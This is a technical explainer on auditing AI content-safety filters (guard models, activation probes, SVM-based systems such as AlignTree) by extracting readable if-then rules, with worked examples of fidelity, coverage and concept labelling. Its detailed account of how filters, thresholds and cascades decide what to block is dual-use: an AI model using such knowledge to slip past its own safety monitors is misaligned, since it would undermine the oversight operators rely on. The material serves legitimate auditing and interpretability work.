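# Extracting Rules from Content-Safety Classifiers to Explain and Audit Them

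## Content filters and what it means to extract rules from one

A content filter is a classifier that decides whether to block or allow a prompt sent to an AI system, or an answer the system produces. The system is usually a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to continue a piece of writing. Developers train the filter on examples labelled harmful or harmless, adjusting its internal numbers until its decisions mostly match the labels. Nobody writes down the reasons for a particular block. Rule extraction is a family of methods, older than today's language models, for approximating such a classifier with if-then statements that a person can read and test.

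The Understanding AI newsletter article *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives a small example of why someone would want to extract rules from a filter. In the launch week of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the question "What is protein?" set off a safety filter, and a less capable model took over. Soon afterwards the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that such a classifier has to learn which topics are in scope, and that tuning it takes time. An outsider might guess that the word "protein" alone was enough for a block, and could write that guess as a rule ("if the prompt mentions proteins, block") and check it against a few hundred other prompts.

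### Where a filter sits and what it is made of

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of defences for language models, sort filters by whether they act on the prompt before the model reads it, on the model's internal computation while it runs, or on the answer afterwards. A filter on the prompt avoids running the main model on prompts it blocks. It cannot catch an innocent-looking request that leads to a harmful answer, so some products screen both the prompt and the answer, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA that includes some NVIDIA models. A single filter can also do both. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe an Anthropic filter that first judges the prompt and then, as the model writes its answer, keeps judging the two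 together, so any rule about that filter has to describe both texts.

Many filters are guard models, which are language models that developers have trained or instructed only to judge content. Current examples include Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Of all filters, guard models come closest to having a written policy, since many work from a list of forbidden categories, and gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy text from its operator. But the written policy leaves much undecided. One NVIDIA guard model uses 23 categories, including "Needs Caution" and "Immoral/Unethical", and what falls under "Needs Caution" depends on billions of learned weights. Guard models are also slow and use a lot of compute for filters, because each check requires an additional run of a language model. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) aims to avoid that extra run.

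A design that needs less computation puts a small classifier on top of a text embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that a separate, compact model computes to represent what a text means. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), by Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, the embedding has 384 numbers. A classifier such as logistic regression turns them into a probability p that the prompt is harmful, and the filter blocks the prompt if p reaches a threshold, by default 0.25. The check takes about 38 milliseconds, compared with 255 for the guard model Llama Guard 2. To catch one family of disguised prompts, Ahmed and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.03. The filter has the same weights at both thresholds but blocks different prompts, so an auditor can't assume that rules describing it at one threshold also describe it at the other.

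Probes don't need a separate embedding. As a language model reads a prompt, it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer of the network. A probe is a small classifier that takes those activations as input. Since the model has to compute them anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. The simplest version multiplies each token's activations by a fixed set of weights, adds up the products, and averages over the tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in its Gemini models. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, in one test set, probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound harmful.

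Large deployments tend to chain these parts together. Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade with two thresholds. The probe allows prompts that score below the lower threshold and blocks those that score above the upper one, and a language model decides the rest. The cascade called the language model on about 8% of prompts and had a lower error rate than either part alone, though with wide error bars. The Anthropic system is similar. A linear probe screens everything, and a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier, checks whatever the first stage flags. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on production traffic in shadow mode, meaning without acting on its decisions, it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. Because a block from such a system can depend on more than one part, a set of rules that fits the probe perfectly may still describe the system badly.

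### Kernel machines, and why nobody can read a policy off one

Much of the literature on rule extraction concerns an older type of classifier, the kernel machine, which scores an input by its weighted similarity to stored training examples. The best-known kind is the support vector machine, or SVM. Researchers still use SVMs in some new safety filters. For example, Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026), in *AlignTree*, built a filter around SVMs and tested it on nine open models of up to 12 billion parameters. AlignTree is a research system, so it provides little evidence about what companies use.

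AlignTree filters prompts using the language model's activations. Goren and colleagues train one SVM for each layer at each of eight token positions (the first three and last five of the prompt) to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which makes 256 SVMs for a model with 32 layers. They keep the most accurate ones, half as many as there are layers (16 in this example), and convert each SVM's raw score into a probability. They also measure how far the activations point in a "refusal direction", computed from the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. A random forest of 50 shallow decision trees combines the probabilities and these measurements into one score, and the filter blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

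The SVMs use a curved boundary between harmful and harmless, which helps a good deal on some models but not on all. With the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 91% of attempts to get malware succeeded without a defence, 4% with AlignTree, and 61% when Goren and colleagues restricted the SVMs to straight boundaries. On the largest Gemma 3 model, the straight version did slightly better than the curved one (8% against 10%).

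An SVM computes the following score for an input x:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

Here x is the new prompt as a list of numbers, such as its activations at one layer. Each xᵢ is a training example in the same form, and yᵢ is its label, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. The weight αᵢ is never negative. Training sets it to zero for many examples, which drop out of the sum, and the remaining examples are the support vectors. The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, and the constant b shifts the score up or down. Used on its own, the SVM blocks a prompt when f(x) is above zero. AlignTree uses the radial basis function kernel, whose standard form is K(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²). It equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant γ sets how quickly it falls.

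Suppose a toy SVM has three support vectors, one harmful with weight 0.8 and two harmless with weights 0.5 and 0.3, and b = −0.02. A new prompt has similarity 0.6 to the harmful example, and 0.7 and 0.2 to the harmless ones. The score is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.05, so the SVM blocks the prompt. The stored example most similar to the prompt is harmless, so even the simple explanation that the SVM blocked the prompt because it resembles that example would be wrong.

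Although every quantity in this calculation is visible, together they don't form a policy that an auditor can read. A real SVM may keep hundreds of support vectors, and with this kernel every one of them adds something to the score of every prompt. The activations that make up x are unlabeled, so nothing marks the 1,907th as being about weapons or chemistry. An auditor who has the training prompts can look up the text behind each xᵢ, which helps a little, but must still work out what the weighted examples have in common. A linear kernel would at least let the sum be reduced to one weight per activation, but the radial basis function does not. In AlignTree, the sign of f(x) is also not the final decision, because the random forest combines the SVMs with each other and with the refusal measurements.

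### Rules and how to score them

In an audit, a rule is an if-then statement whose conditions describe some inputs and whose conclusion is "block" or "allow". The input properties that the conditions may use, such as words, topics or length, make up the rule vocabulary. A rule set also needs a default decision for inputs that no rule covers.

Suppose an auditor has extracted one rule from a filter: if the prompt contains "kill", "bomb" or "poison", block it. Otherwise, the default decision is to allow it. Ten invented prompts are enough to show how the usual measures work.

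| Prompt | Correct label | Filter | Rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a frozen program? | allow | block | block |
| Which houseplants could poison my cat? | allow | block | block |
| Tell me how to build a bomb | block | block | block |
| Who worked on the first atomic bomb? | allow | allow | block |
| Write an e-mail that tricks people out of their passwords | block | block | allow (default) |
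| Help me track my ex without her noticing | block | allow | allow (default) |
| Give me a recipe for lentil soup | allow | allow | allow (default) |
| Translate "good morning" into Welsh | allow | allow | allow (default) |
| Explain photosynthesis to a child | allow | allow | allow (default) |
| Draft a note to my landlord about the heating | allow | allow | allow (default) |

Coverage is the share of inputs that meet a rule's conditions. Four prompts out of ten contain one of the words, so coverage is 40%. Rule precision is the share of those covered inputs on which the filter decides as the rule predicts. It does so on three of the four, so rule precision is 75%. Unlike precision in ordinary classifier testing, rule precision does not depend on the correct labels.

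Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rule set and the filter give the same decision, right or wrong. They disagree on the prompts about the atomic bomb and the password e-mail, so fidelity is 80%. Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the correct labels. The rule set is right on five prompts (50%) and the filter on seven (70%). The prompt about tracking an ex raises fidelity but lowers accuracy, because the filter and the rule set make the same mistake on it.

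A poor rule set can have high fidelity when the filter rarely blocks anything. If a filter blocks 0.05% of its traffic, an empty rule set that allows everything by default agrees with the filter 99.95% of the time.

### Explaining the filter or replacing it

If the auditor adds a condition to the rule, so that a prompt must contain one of the three words and also ask for help with a crime, the rule set allows the prompts about the frozen program, the houseplants and the atomic bomb. Accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, which is higher than the filter's own accuracy, but fidelity drops from 80% to 70%. The new rule set would make a better filter than the old one, but it describes the existing filter less faithfully. A reader would not learn from it that the filter blocks people for asking about frozen programs.

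Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Write R(x) for the rule set's decision on an input, F(x) for the original classifier's and h(x) for the correct one. Then, with P for the share of test inputs on which the statement in brackets holds:

fidelity = 1 − P(R(x) ≠ F(x))

accuracy = 1 − P(R(x) ≠ h(x))

When the filter is wrong about an input x, F(x) and h(x) differ, so the rules can match only one of them. Fidelity also limits how much the rules' accuracy can differ from the filter's. Where the rules and the filter agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the inputs on which they disagree can make their accuracies differ. If fidelity is 80%, the rules' accuracy must be within 20 percentage points of the filter's, and if fidelity is 100%, the two accuracies are equal.

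Zhou proposed separating rules meant to replace a classifier from rules meant to explain it. A readable replacement should be judged by its accuracy, regardless of fidelity, while an explanation should be judged by its fidelity, regardless of accuracy. If the goal is to understand the original, rules that are more accurate than it are a bad sign, since they cannot be showing how it works. Zhou regarded replacement as the main goal of the field and understanding as secondary, but for an audit, understanding comes first.

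Correct labels are still useful to an auditor. Fidelity shows that the filter blocks prompts containing "poison", but an auditor can only determine whether it should block them by using labels, or a policy to derive them from. The auditor can then use the labels to judge the filter on the inputs a rule covers, but should not use them to choose which rules to keep.

The confusion that Zhou complained of matters to anyone choosing an existing method. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, observe that earlier work on extracting rules from tree ensembles (random forests and their relatives) compared methods on predictive performance and neglected fidelity. A method may have scored well in that literature because its rules corrected the model's mistakes, which are exactly what an audit is meant to find. Bonasera and Carrizosa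 also distinguish external fidelity, the agreement between decisions defined above, from internal fidelity, the extent to which the rules reach those decisions in the same way as the model. For example, the filter in the table might be reacting to a violent tone rather than to the three words themselves. Its decisions would look much the same either way, and internal fidelity is notoriously hard to measure.

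### What the method may look at

The standard division of rule extraction methods comes from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) and is based on the access to the classifier that each method uses. The paper covers neural networks, but the division applies to filters of every kind. A decompositional method uses the classifier's parts. In a neural network, it derives rules for each unit and then merges them; in an SVM, the parts are the support vectors, their weights and the constant b. A pedagogical method uses only the classifier's decisions, recording them for a set of inputs and looking for rules that connect the two. Eclectic methods combine both approaches. For example, one might take the support vectors out of an SVM, classify them with the SVM, and fit rules to the results. A later extension added a category for methods that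 turn certain networks into finite-state machines, which matters little for filters.

An auditor's access to a classifier often determines which extraction method is practical. OpenAI's moderation model is available only as a hosted service, so an outsider has to extract rules from its outputs alone. Anyone can download the weights of Llama Guard, but an eight-billion-parameter network is hard to analyze unit by unit, so many audits of guard models will probably be pedagogical as well. Probes and SVMs are small enough to examine internally, but only if the developer gives the auditor access.

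Even a filter's decisions may be hidden. Anthropic originally planned to reduce the quality of Fable 5's responses, without telling the user, when prompts seemed aimed at developing rival models. After an outcry, the company switched to an open downgrade by the following evening, Understanding AI reports. Under the original plan, a pedagogical method would have had no visible decisions to learn from.

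Full access does not guarantee exact rules either. Zhou cites a proof that extracting rules from trained neural networks is in many cases NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it exactly in reasonable time for large networks. Practical methods extract approximate rules, so their accuracy has to be evaluated.

Andrews and colleagues proposed four criteria for judging extracted rules. Fidelity and accuracy are the measures from the table. The third, consistency, holds when rules from different training sessions classify the test inputs in the same way. An auditor can apply the idea by repeating the extraction on a fresh sample of prompts. If the first run yields a rule about weapons, the second yields one about prompt length, and the two disagree on many inputs, neither deserves much trust. Researchers usually measure the fourth, comprehensibility, by counting the rules and the conditions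 in each. Higher fidelity tends to reduce comprehensibility because matching the filter more closely tends to take more rules. Following Zhou, an auditor who wants to explain a filter would keep fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility and drop accuracy.

Counting rules and conditions is a crude measure of comprehensibility. "If number 212 of the embedding exceeds 0.3, block" is one rule with one condition, but readers can't understand it until someone works out what number 212 represents.

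## Choosing the decision to explain and the words the rules may use

Before extracting rules, an auditor has to decide what they should explain, because rules that explain the filter's score can contain quite different words from rules that explain its decision to block or allow.

### The score or the decision

A feature can have a large effect on a classifier's score without changing its decision, or a small effect that reverses it. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) shows that this is a general problem with methods that rank features by their effect on a score. Suppose a filter blocks any prompt that scores 0.25 or more. Deleting "weapon" from one prompt lowers its score from 0.90 to 0.50, and no other word affects the score as much, but the filter still blocks the prompt. Deleting "quietly" from another prompt lowers its score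 only from 0.27 to 0.24, but the filter then lets the prompt through.

An audit of what a filter blocks should therefore explain the filter's decisions to block or allow prompts at the threshold the operator has deployed. Scores are still useful because they show which prompts were close calls and what the filter would do at other thresholds. But a difference in scores doesn't always change what gets blocked. If prompts in one dialect score 0.10 and prompts in another score 0.20, the filter above allows them all. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) makes the same distinction when testing whether a classifier favours one group of people. It tests the decisions directly and calls its tests on scores proxies.

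### Which prompts

The measures from the previous section are all shares of some collection of prompts, so they change when the collection does. For example, the rule "if the prompt mentions a drug, block" might be used to explain a filter that blocks requests to make or sell drugs but allows questions about taking them. Rule precision is 50% on a benchmark where half the drug prompts are about making or selling, but 2% in ordinary traffic, where perhaps 2 in 100 are.

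Benchmarks can also differ from traffic by leaving out ambiguous prompts. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of filters, included a content-moderation prompt only if two authors agreed that it was unambiguously harmful or harmless and that its intent was clearly visible. This allows a fair test of accuracy, but rules extracted from such prompts describe how the filter handles easy cases, while complaints about filters tend to concern hard ones.

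Claims about what users experience should be based on real traffic, but usually only the operator has it, and blocks can be very rare. Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of traffic in shadow mode. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about five blocks, too few to learn rules from. An auditor with access to the logs can oversample blocked prompts, then weight each sampled prompt to restore the original proportions when computing coverage or fidelity.

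For a dispute about one topic, such as biology, it makes sense to collect prompts on that topic alone, including many that a reasonable person would allow. The resulting rules hold only for prompts on that topic. Pitsiorlas and colleagues similarly state their verdicts only for the fixed pool of inputs they tested.

### What the auditor can see

According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers can often only query a system, while internal teams may see everything. Pedagogical extraction needs only the filter's decisions, which are also enough for much ordinary benchmarking. *Poly-Guard* (2025), for example, compared 19 guard models on their block-or-allow outputs. With scores, an auditor can also see which decisions were close and what the filter would decide at other thresholds. With weights, the auditor can also use decompositional methods and run the filter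 on as many prompts as the hardware can handle.

Access to a classifier's internals does not always help an auditor much. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the information the networks received. One task was to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Access to the classifier's internals reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network was large enough to use them. Their explanation is that the outputs already contain the information needed to compare the two averages. Coverage, rule precision and fidelity are also averages over decisions, so an auditor who wants to measure them better should probably ask for more queries before asking for weights.

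Decisions alone don't help with another task, detecting a developer who answers a query with the classifier's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured success as the probability that the auditing network ranks a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only decisions, the result stayed at about 0.5 however many queries the network got. It rose by 0.08 on average when the network also saw the raw score, and by roughly another 0.11 when it saw the hidden layers. The classifiers were tiny, with five numbers as input, so the sizes of these gains may not carry over to real filters. The problem with decisions does carry over, because a bare "allow" doesn't show which prompt produced it. Anyone extracting rules from answers that the developer supplies has to trust that they are the filter's answers to those prompts.

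Access to the weights also has a drawback, because a downloaded guard model comes without the operator's threshold or the other parts of the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to query the system, because the results reflect how it behaves in practice. An auditor who can get both the weights and query access would do well to extract rules from the weights and check them against the live product. Documentation, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts as a separate kind of access, helps rule extraction mainly because a written policy or a list of training categories suggests what the rules should be able to mention.

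### Four ways to describe a blocked prompt

The rule vocabulary probably affects readability more than any other choice. The example filter in the previous section wrongly blocked the prompt "How do I kill a frozen program?" Here is that prompt in four vocabularies.

| Vocabulary | Description of the prompt | A rule that covers it | Another prompt the rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | how, do, I, kill, a, frozen, program | If it contains "kill", block | Help me kill my neighbour |
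| Word pairs | how do, do I, I kill, kill a, a frozen, frozen program | If it contains "kill a", block | How do I kill a wasp? |
| Groups of related words | Violence: 1 of 3 content words. Computing: 1 of 3 | If at least a quarter of the content words concern violence, block | Who shot Lincoln? |
| Named concepts | Asks for instructions: yes. Violent act: no. Harmless phrase that sounds violent: yes | If it asks for instructions and has a harmless phrase that sounds violent, block | How do I kill the lights? |

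Anyone can check whether a prompt contains "kill", and two people will always agree on the answer. But a single word covers few prompts, so describing a whole filter with single-word rules can take hundreds of them. Auditors sometimes limit the words the rules may use, and one extraction on news articles used only 200 features. Word pairs capture a little context but appear in even fewer prompts. Groups of words cover more prompts, but the conditions they create need some explanation.

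Only the last rule in the table states the filter's mistake outright. *REMEDy* (Piano, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) provides a ready-made vocabulary of this kind, with 14 labels for malicious content, six for its targets and one for harmless content that looks harmful. The labels are applied to phrases in context. In "Explain how to steal from a church", the words "steal from a church" are a crime act and "church" is a target location, whereas "kill the lights" is harmless. The data set has 6,011 prompts, about half of them unsafe. The vocabulary has no label for "asks for instructions", so an auditor would have to add one.

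Without the "harmless" label, "violent act" would be the only concept related to violence, so the prompt about the frozen program would look like any other request for instructions, and no rule could explain why the filter blocked it. Named concepts record what a sensible reader sees in a prompt, but the filter may be reacting to a single word, the length of the prompt, or text in capitals. It is safer to give the extraction method both words and concepts, along with a few plain properties such as length and language, and see which ones it uses.

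### Embedding coordinates and neurons

For a filter that works on an embedding, a single coordinate of the embedding need not mean anything, which makes coordinates a poor vocabulary for rules even though they are the filter's actual inputs. Suppose we multiply every embedding x by the same rotation matrix Q. A linear classifier with weights w computes the same score if its weights rotate too, because (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x. An SVM with the radial basis function kernel also gives the same results, because it depends only on distances and ‖Qxᵢ − Qx‖ = ‖xᵢ − x‖. The filter makes exactly the same decisions, but coordinate 212 is now a mixture of many of the old coordinates, so every rule about the old coordinate 212 is useless. Rules about coordinates also tend to be long, because a condition like "coordinate 212 exceeds 0.3" cuts straight across one axis, and matching a slanted boundary takes a staircase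 of such cuts.

A neuron inside a language model is a better candidate, since the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a rotation would change what the network computes. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. A rule about a neuron still needs a description of that neuron in words, and the auditor needs access to the activations.

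### What grouping features does to the rules

Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, tested whether groups of features, which they call metafeatures, make better rules than the original features. They used nine data sets. Seven record behaviour, such as films watched or Facebook pages liked, and most of these are used to predict gender. The other two contain text, and the tasks are to recognise positive tweets among tweets about airlines and posts about atheism among news posts. For each data set, they trained a logistic regression on the original features (up to 190,991) and then extracted rules from it.

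Ready-made categories existed for only two of the data sets, so an algorithm formed the groups for all nine. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the table X, with one row per input and one column per feature, by the product of two smaller tables:

X ≈ LR

Each row of R represents one of k groups and gives the weight of each feature in that group. Ramon and colleagues assigned each feature only to the group where its weight is largest. To get an input's value for a group, they added up the input's features in that group and divided by the number of features the input has. They tried values of k from 10 to 1,000 and kept the one with the highest fidelity on separate validation data.

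Ramon and colleagues took the rules from a decision tree trained on the logistic regression's decisions instead of the correct labels. Each path from the top of the tree to an end point is one rule. They limited the tree to five levels, which allows at most 32 rules with at most five conditions each.

With groups, fidelity rose on eight of the nine data sets, by 6 percentage points on average. Two behavioural data sets account for most of the average gain, and the median gain was 3 points. On text the groups made almost no difference: fidelity went from 90.5% to 90.8% for the tweets and from 96.4% to 96.1% for the news posts. High fidelity on the news posts is also easy to reach, because Ramon and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier would assign about 4% of posts to atheism. A rule set that always predicts "not atheism" would therefore also score about 96%.

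One of the two large gains, on data from a dating site, is somewhat suspect. Ramon and colleagues report that a variant of the grouping method extracted rules with 93.1% fidelity and 99.6% accuracy from a classifier with 82.7% accuracy. Rules that disagree with a classifier on 7% of inputs cannot differ from it by 17 points in accuracy, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The gain in fidelity remained statistically significant when they left this data set out.

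The study fixed the maximum length of the rules in advance, so it provides little evidence on whether groups shorten them. Within that limit, the best tree depth stayed the same on five data sets, grew on three and shrank on one. Stability, the extent to which rule sets from resampled data use the same features, did not reliably improve either, and it fell on the two text data sets (from 33% to 18%, and from 26% to 16%). The study also did not survey people on whether they understood the groups. For a text filter, the reason to group words would therefore be readability, and an auditor should check that the groups are readable.

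Two of the researchers returned to rule extraction in *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints* (Ramon, Farrokhnia and colleagues, 2021), which predicts personality from the spending of 6,408 people. They chose rules partly because rules explain classifications rather than scores. They also warn that features that matter today may not matter later, because behaviour changes. A vocabulary for prompts will age in the same way as slang and disguises change. Named concepts are the newer alternative to statistical groups, and language models can now propose them as well as label them.

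### The cost of letting a machine label the concepts

Somebody has to decide whether each prompt asks for instructions or describes a violent act. Piano and colleagues labelled their first 1,000 prompts by hand, then had a language model suggest labels and people review every one. An audit with 100,000 prompts will probably have to rely on the model without human review, and its labelling mistakes will affect the measured quality of the rules.

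Suppose a filter blocks a prompt exactly when a certain concept is present, and the concept is present in 20% of prompts. The rule "if the concept is present, block" then describes the filter exactly. The auditor uses a concept detector that is right 90% of the time, both when the concept is present and when it is absent. Out of 1,000 prompts, 200 contain the concept, and the detector finds it in 180 of them. It also wrongly reports the concept in 80 of the other 800. The rule therefore appears to cover 260 prompts, but the filter blocks only 180 of them, so the rule's measured precision is 69%. The rule and the filter agree on those 180 prompts and on the 720 where the detector correctly reports nothing, so fidelity is 90%. An auditor who discards rules below 80% precision would discard the correct explanation.

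A worse explanation can even score higher than the true rule on both precision and fidelity. Suppose a word appears in 150 of the 200 blocked prompts and in 30 of the 800 allowed ones. A computer detects words without error, so the rule "if the word is present, block" scores 83% precision and 92% fidelity.

Rare concepts suffer most. If the concept is present in a share π of prompts and the detector is right with probability a either way, the true rule's measured precision is

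πa / (πa + (1 − π)(1 − a))

With a at 90% and π at 1%, that comes to 8%. Fidelity is still 90%, but an empty rule set would reach 99%.

Even a better detector would leave precision well short of 100%. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a language model written descriptions of neurons, and it predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy when the comparison was random text. A concept detector that was right 95% of the time, both when the concept was present and when it was absent, would raise the precision in the 20% example to 83%. Random text is also an easy comparison, and a detector is most likely to make mistakes on prompts like "kill the lights".

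The calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's decisions. If both are language models and both classify "kill the lights" as violent, the detector will wrongly find violence in prompts that the filter blocks, and the rule "if the prompt describes a violent act, block" will seem more accurate than it is. Labelling a few hundred prompts by hand, with extra ones from among those the filter blocks, guards against both errors. The auditor can then measure the rule's accuracy directly and estimate the detector's error rates separately for blocked and allowed prompts.

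## Extracting rules from a kernel machine's support vectors

Decompositional methods for SVMs differ in how they turn support vectors, the training examples the SVM stores, into if-then rules. Applying them to a filter small enough to check by hand shows what each method gets right and wrong.

### A filter with two support vectors

Suppose a filter describes every prompt by two features between 0 and 1. The first, x₁, measures how much of the prompt is about weapons, and the second, x₂, how clearly the prompt has a fictional setting. The filter has two support vectors, both with weight 1. One is the point (1, 0), a prompt entirely about weapons with no fiction in it, and its label is "block". The other is (1, 1), equally about weapons but wholly fictional, and its label is "allow". With the radial basis function kernel at γ = 1 and b = −0.4, the filter blocks a prompt when

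exp(−[(1 − x₁)² + x₂²]) − exp(−[(1 − x₁)² + (1 − x₂)²]) > 0.4

The left side, the kernel sum, is the prompt's similarity to the blocked example minus its similarity to the allowed one.

An auditor might propose the rule "if x₁ is at least 0.7 and x₂ is at most 0.1, block", which covers a rectangle on a plot of the two features. The kernel sum rises with x₁ and falls with x₂ as long as x₂ is below 0.5, so its lowest value in the rectangle is at the corner (0.7, 0.1). The sum there is 0.905 − 0.407 = 0.50, so the filter blocks everything in the rectangle, but it also blocks a lot outside it.

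A larger box, "x₁ at least 0.4, x₂ at most 0.2", covers most of what the first one missed. But at its corner (0.4, 0.2), the kernel sum is 0.670 − 0.368 = 0.30, below the 0.4 needed, so the filter allows prompts there. The table compares these two boxes with an empty rule set and with a box close to the largest that makes no mistakes, assuming prompts are spread evenly over the square.

| Rule for "block" | Share of blocked prompts covered | Rule precision | Fidelity |
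|---|---|---|---|
| None (allow everything) | 0% | – | 89% |
| x₁ ≥ 0.7 and x₂ ≤ 0.1 | 27% | 100% | 92% |
| x₁ ≥ 0.58 and x₂ ≤ 0.16 | 60% | 100% | 96% |
| x₁ ≥ 0.4 and x₂ ≤ 0.2 | 93% | 87% | 98% |

The box with a corner that crosses the filter's boundary has the highest fidelity. An auditor who accepts only boxes without mistakes can still describe the filter closely, but needs several boxes, arranged like stairs along the curved boundary.

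### Boxes around clusters of examples

Núñez, Angulo and Català (2002) proposed an early method of this kind, SVM+Prototypes, in *Rule extraction from support vector machines*. The method puts boxes around clusters of training examples and uses the support vectors to decide how far each box extends.

1. Train the SVM and separate the examples it blocks from those it allows.
2. Treat each class as a single cluster and compute its centre, the prototype.
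3. Find the support vector in the cluster that is farthest from the prototype. Draw a box with the prototype at its centre and that support vector at a corner.
4. Apply the partition test. A box needs splitting if its prototype or one of its corners falls in the other class, or if it contains a support vector of the other class.
5. Turn every box that passes into a rule. If m boxes need splitting, take the examples in them, form m + 1 new clusters, and go back to step 3.
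6. Stop when no box needs splitting or after a fixed number of rounds. In the second case, turn the remaining boxes into rules anyway.

Suppose the two-feature filter's blocked training examples are centred at (0.8, 0.1). The only support vector among them is (1, 0), so the first box runs from 0.6 to 1 on x₁ and from 0 to 0.2 on x₂. At the corner (0.6, 0.2) the kernel sum is 0.37, so the filter allows prompts there and the box needs splitting. If one of the new clusters is centred at (0.9, 0.05) and contains the same support vector, its box, which runs from 0.8 to 1 on x₁ and from 0 to 0.1 on x₂, passes and becomes a rule.

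Step 6 deserves an auditor's attention because boxes that failed the partition test can end up in the rule set, where they look the same as boxes that passed. Even a box that passed can be wrong, because with many support vectors, a curved boundary can leave allowed prompts in the middle of a box whose corners are all blocked.

A second version of the method uses ellipsoids instead of boxes. An ellipsoid can tilt, so it follows a slanted boundary better, but its rule is an inequality containing the squares and products of all the features. Few readers could tell from such an inequality which prompts it covers.

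Núñez and colleagues tested both versions on twelve artificial data sets, each with 160 training examples and 100 test examples. The SVM's error ranged from 2% to 16%, and the rules' error was always within 4 percentage points of it. The average error was 6.5% for the SVM, 7.4% for the ellipsoids and 7.8% for the boxes. No set needed more than six boxes. They also used the Iris data, where the task is to tell three species of flower apart by four measurements. Over 30 random splits, the average error was 3% for the SVM, 4.6% for the ellipsoids and 4.7% for the boxes.

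These figures compare the rules with the correct labels. Núñez and colleagues do not report fidelity, meaning how often the rules agreed with the SVM, which an audit needs. On the last artificial data set, the SVM was wrong on 16% of test examples and the boxes on 15%. Fidelity could therefore be anywhere from 69%, if they were never wrong on the same example, to 99%, if the SVM was also wrong wherever the boxes were. The error rates on Iris are lower, so the possible range for the boxes is narrower, from 92% to 98%.

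One of the published Iris rules also shows that a rule's error is a poor guide to its coverage. The rule for the species *setosa* requires a petal length between 1.90 and 2.03 centimetres and has a stated error of 0.00, but nearly all the *setosa* flowers in that data set have shorter petals. The range may be a misprint, but a rule could have zero error even if it covered almost none of the flowers it was meant to describe.

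*Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, a 2008 overview by Martens, Huysmans and colleagues, criticizes this method because every rule has a condition on every feature. That is tolerable with four flower measurements but not with hundreds of features. The rules can also contradict each other or leave some inputs uncovered. Code written from the overview's list of steps will be wrong, because the list reverses the outcome of the corner test, although the example beside it is correct.

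### A decision tree fitted to the support vectors

*Eclectic Rule-Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Barakat and Diederich, 2005) uses a standard decision tree learner, C5, to determine the rules' boundaries. The method takes the support vectors from the trained SVM, discards their original labels, and uses the SVM to classify them. C5 then learns rules from the support vectors and their new labels.

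The relabelling matters because an SVM can misclassify its own training examples, and the ones it misclassifies are all support vectors. If a developer labelled a prompt "allow" and the trained filter blocks it, a tree trained on the original label would learn the developer's decision instead of the filter's.

Barakat and Diederich tested the method on four medical data sets.

| | Hepatitis | Diabetes | Heart disease | Breast cancer |
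|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 59 | 247 | 223 | 208 |
| Support vectors | 15 | 85 | 87 | 19 |
| Rules | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Test examples | 73 | 211 | 77 | 208 |
| SVM accuracy | 83% | 95% | 74% | 83% |
| Rule accuracy | 85% | 93% | 82.5% | 82% |
| Fidelity | 96% | 92% | 88% | 91% |

Matching a classifier on 88% to 96% of unseen cases with one to three short rules would be a very good result for an audit, but these figures may be too high because the published procedure for computing fidelity counts a case as a match if any one of the rules agrees with the SVM. The highest figure also comes from the least balanced dataset, hepatitis, in which 48 of the 59 training patients belong to one class. A rule set that always predicted that class might have agreed with the SVM most of the time.

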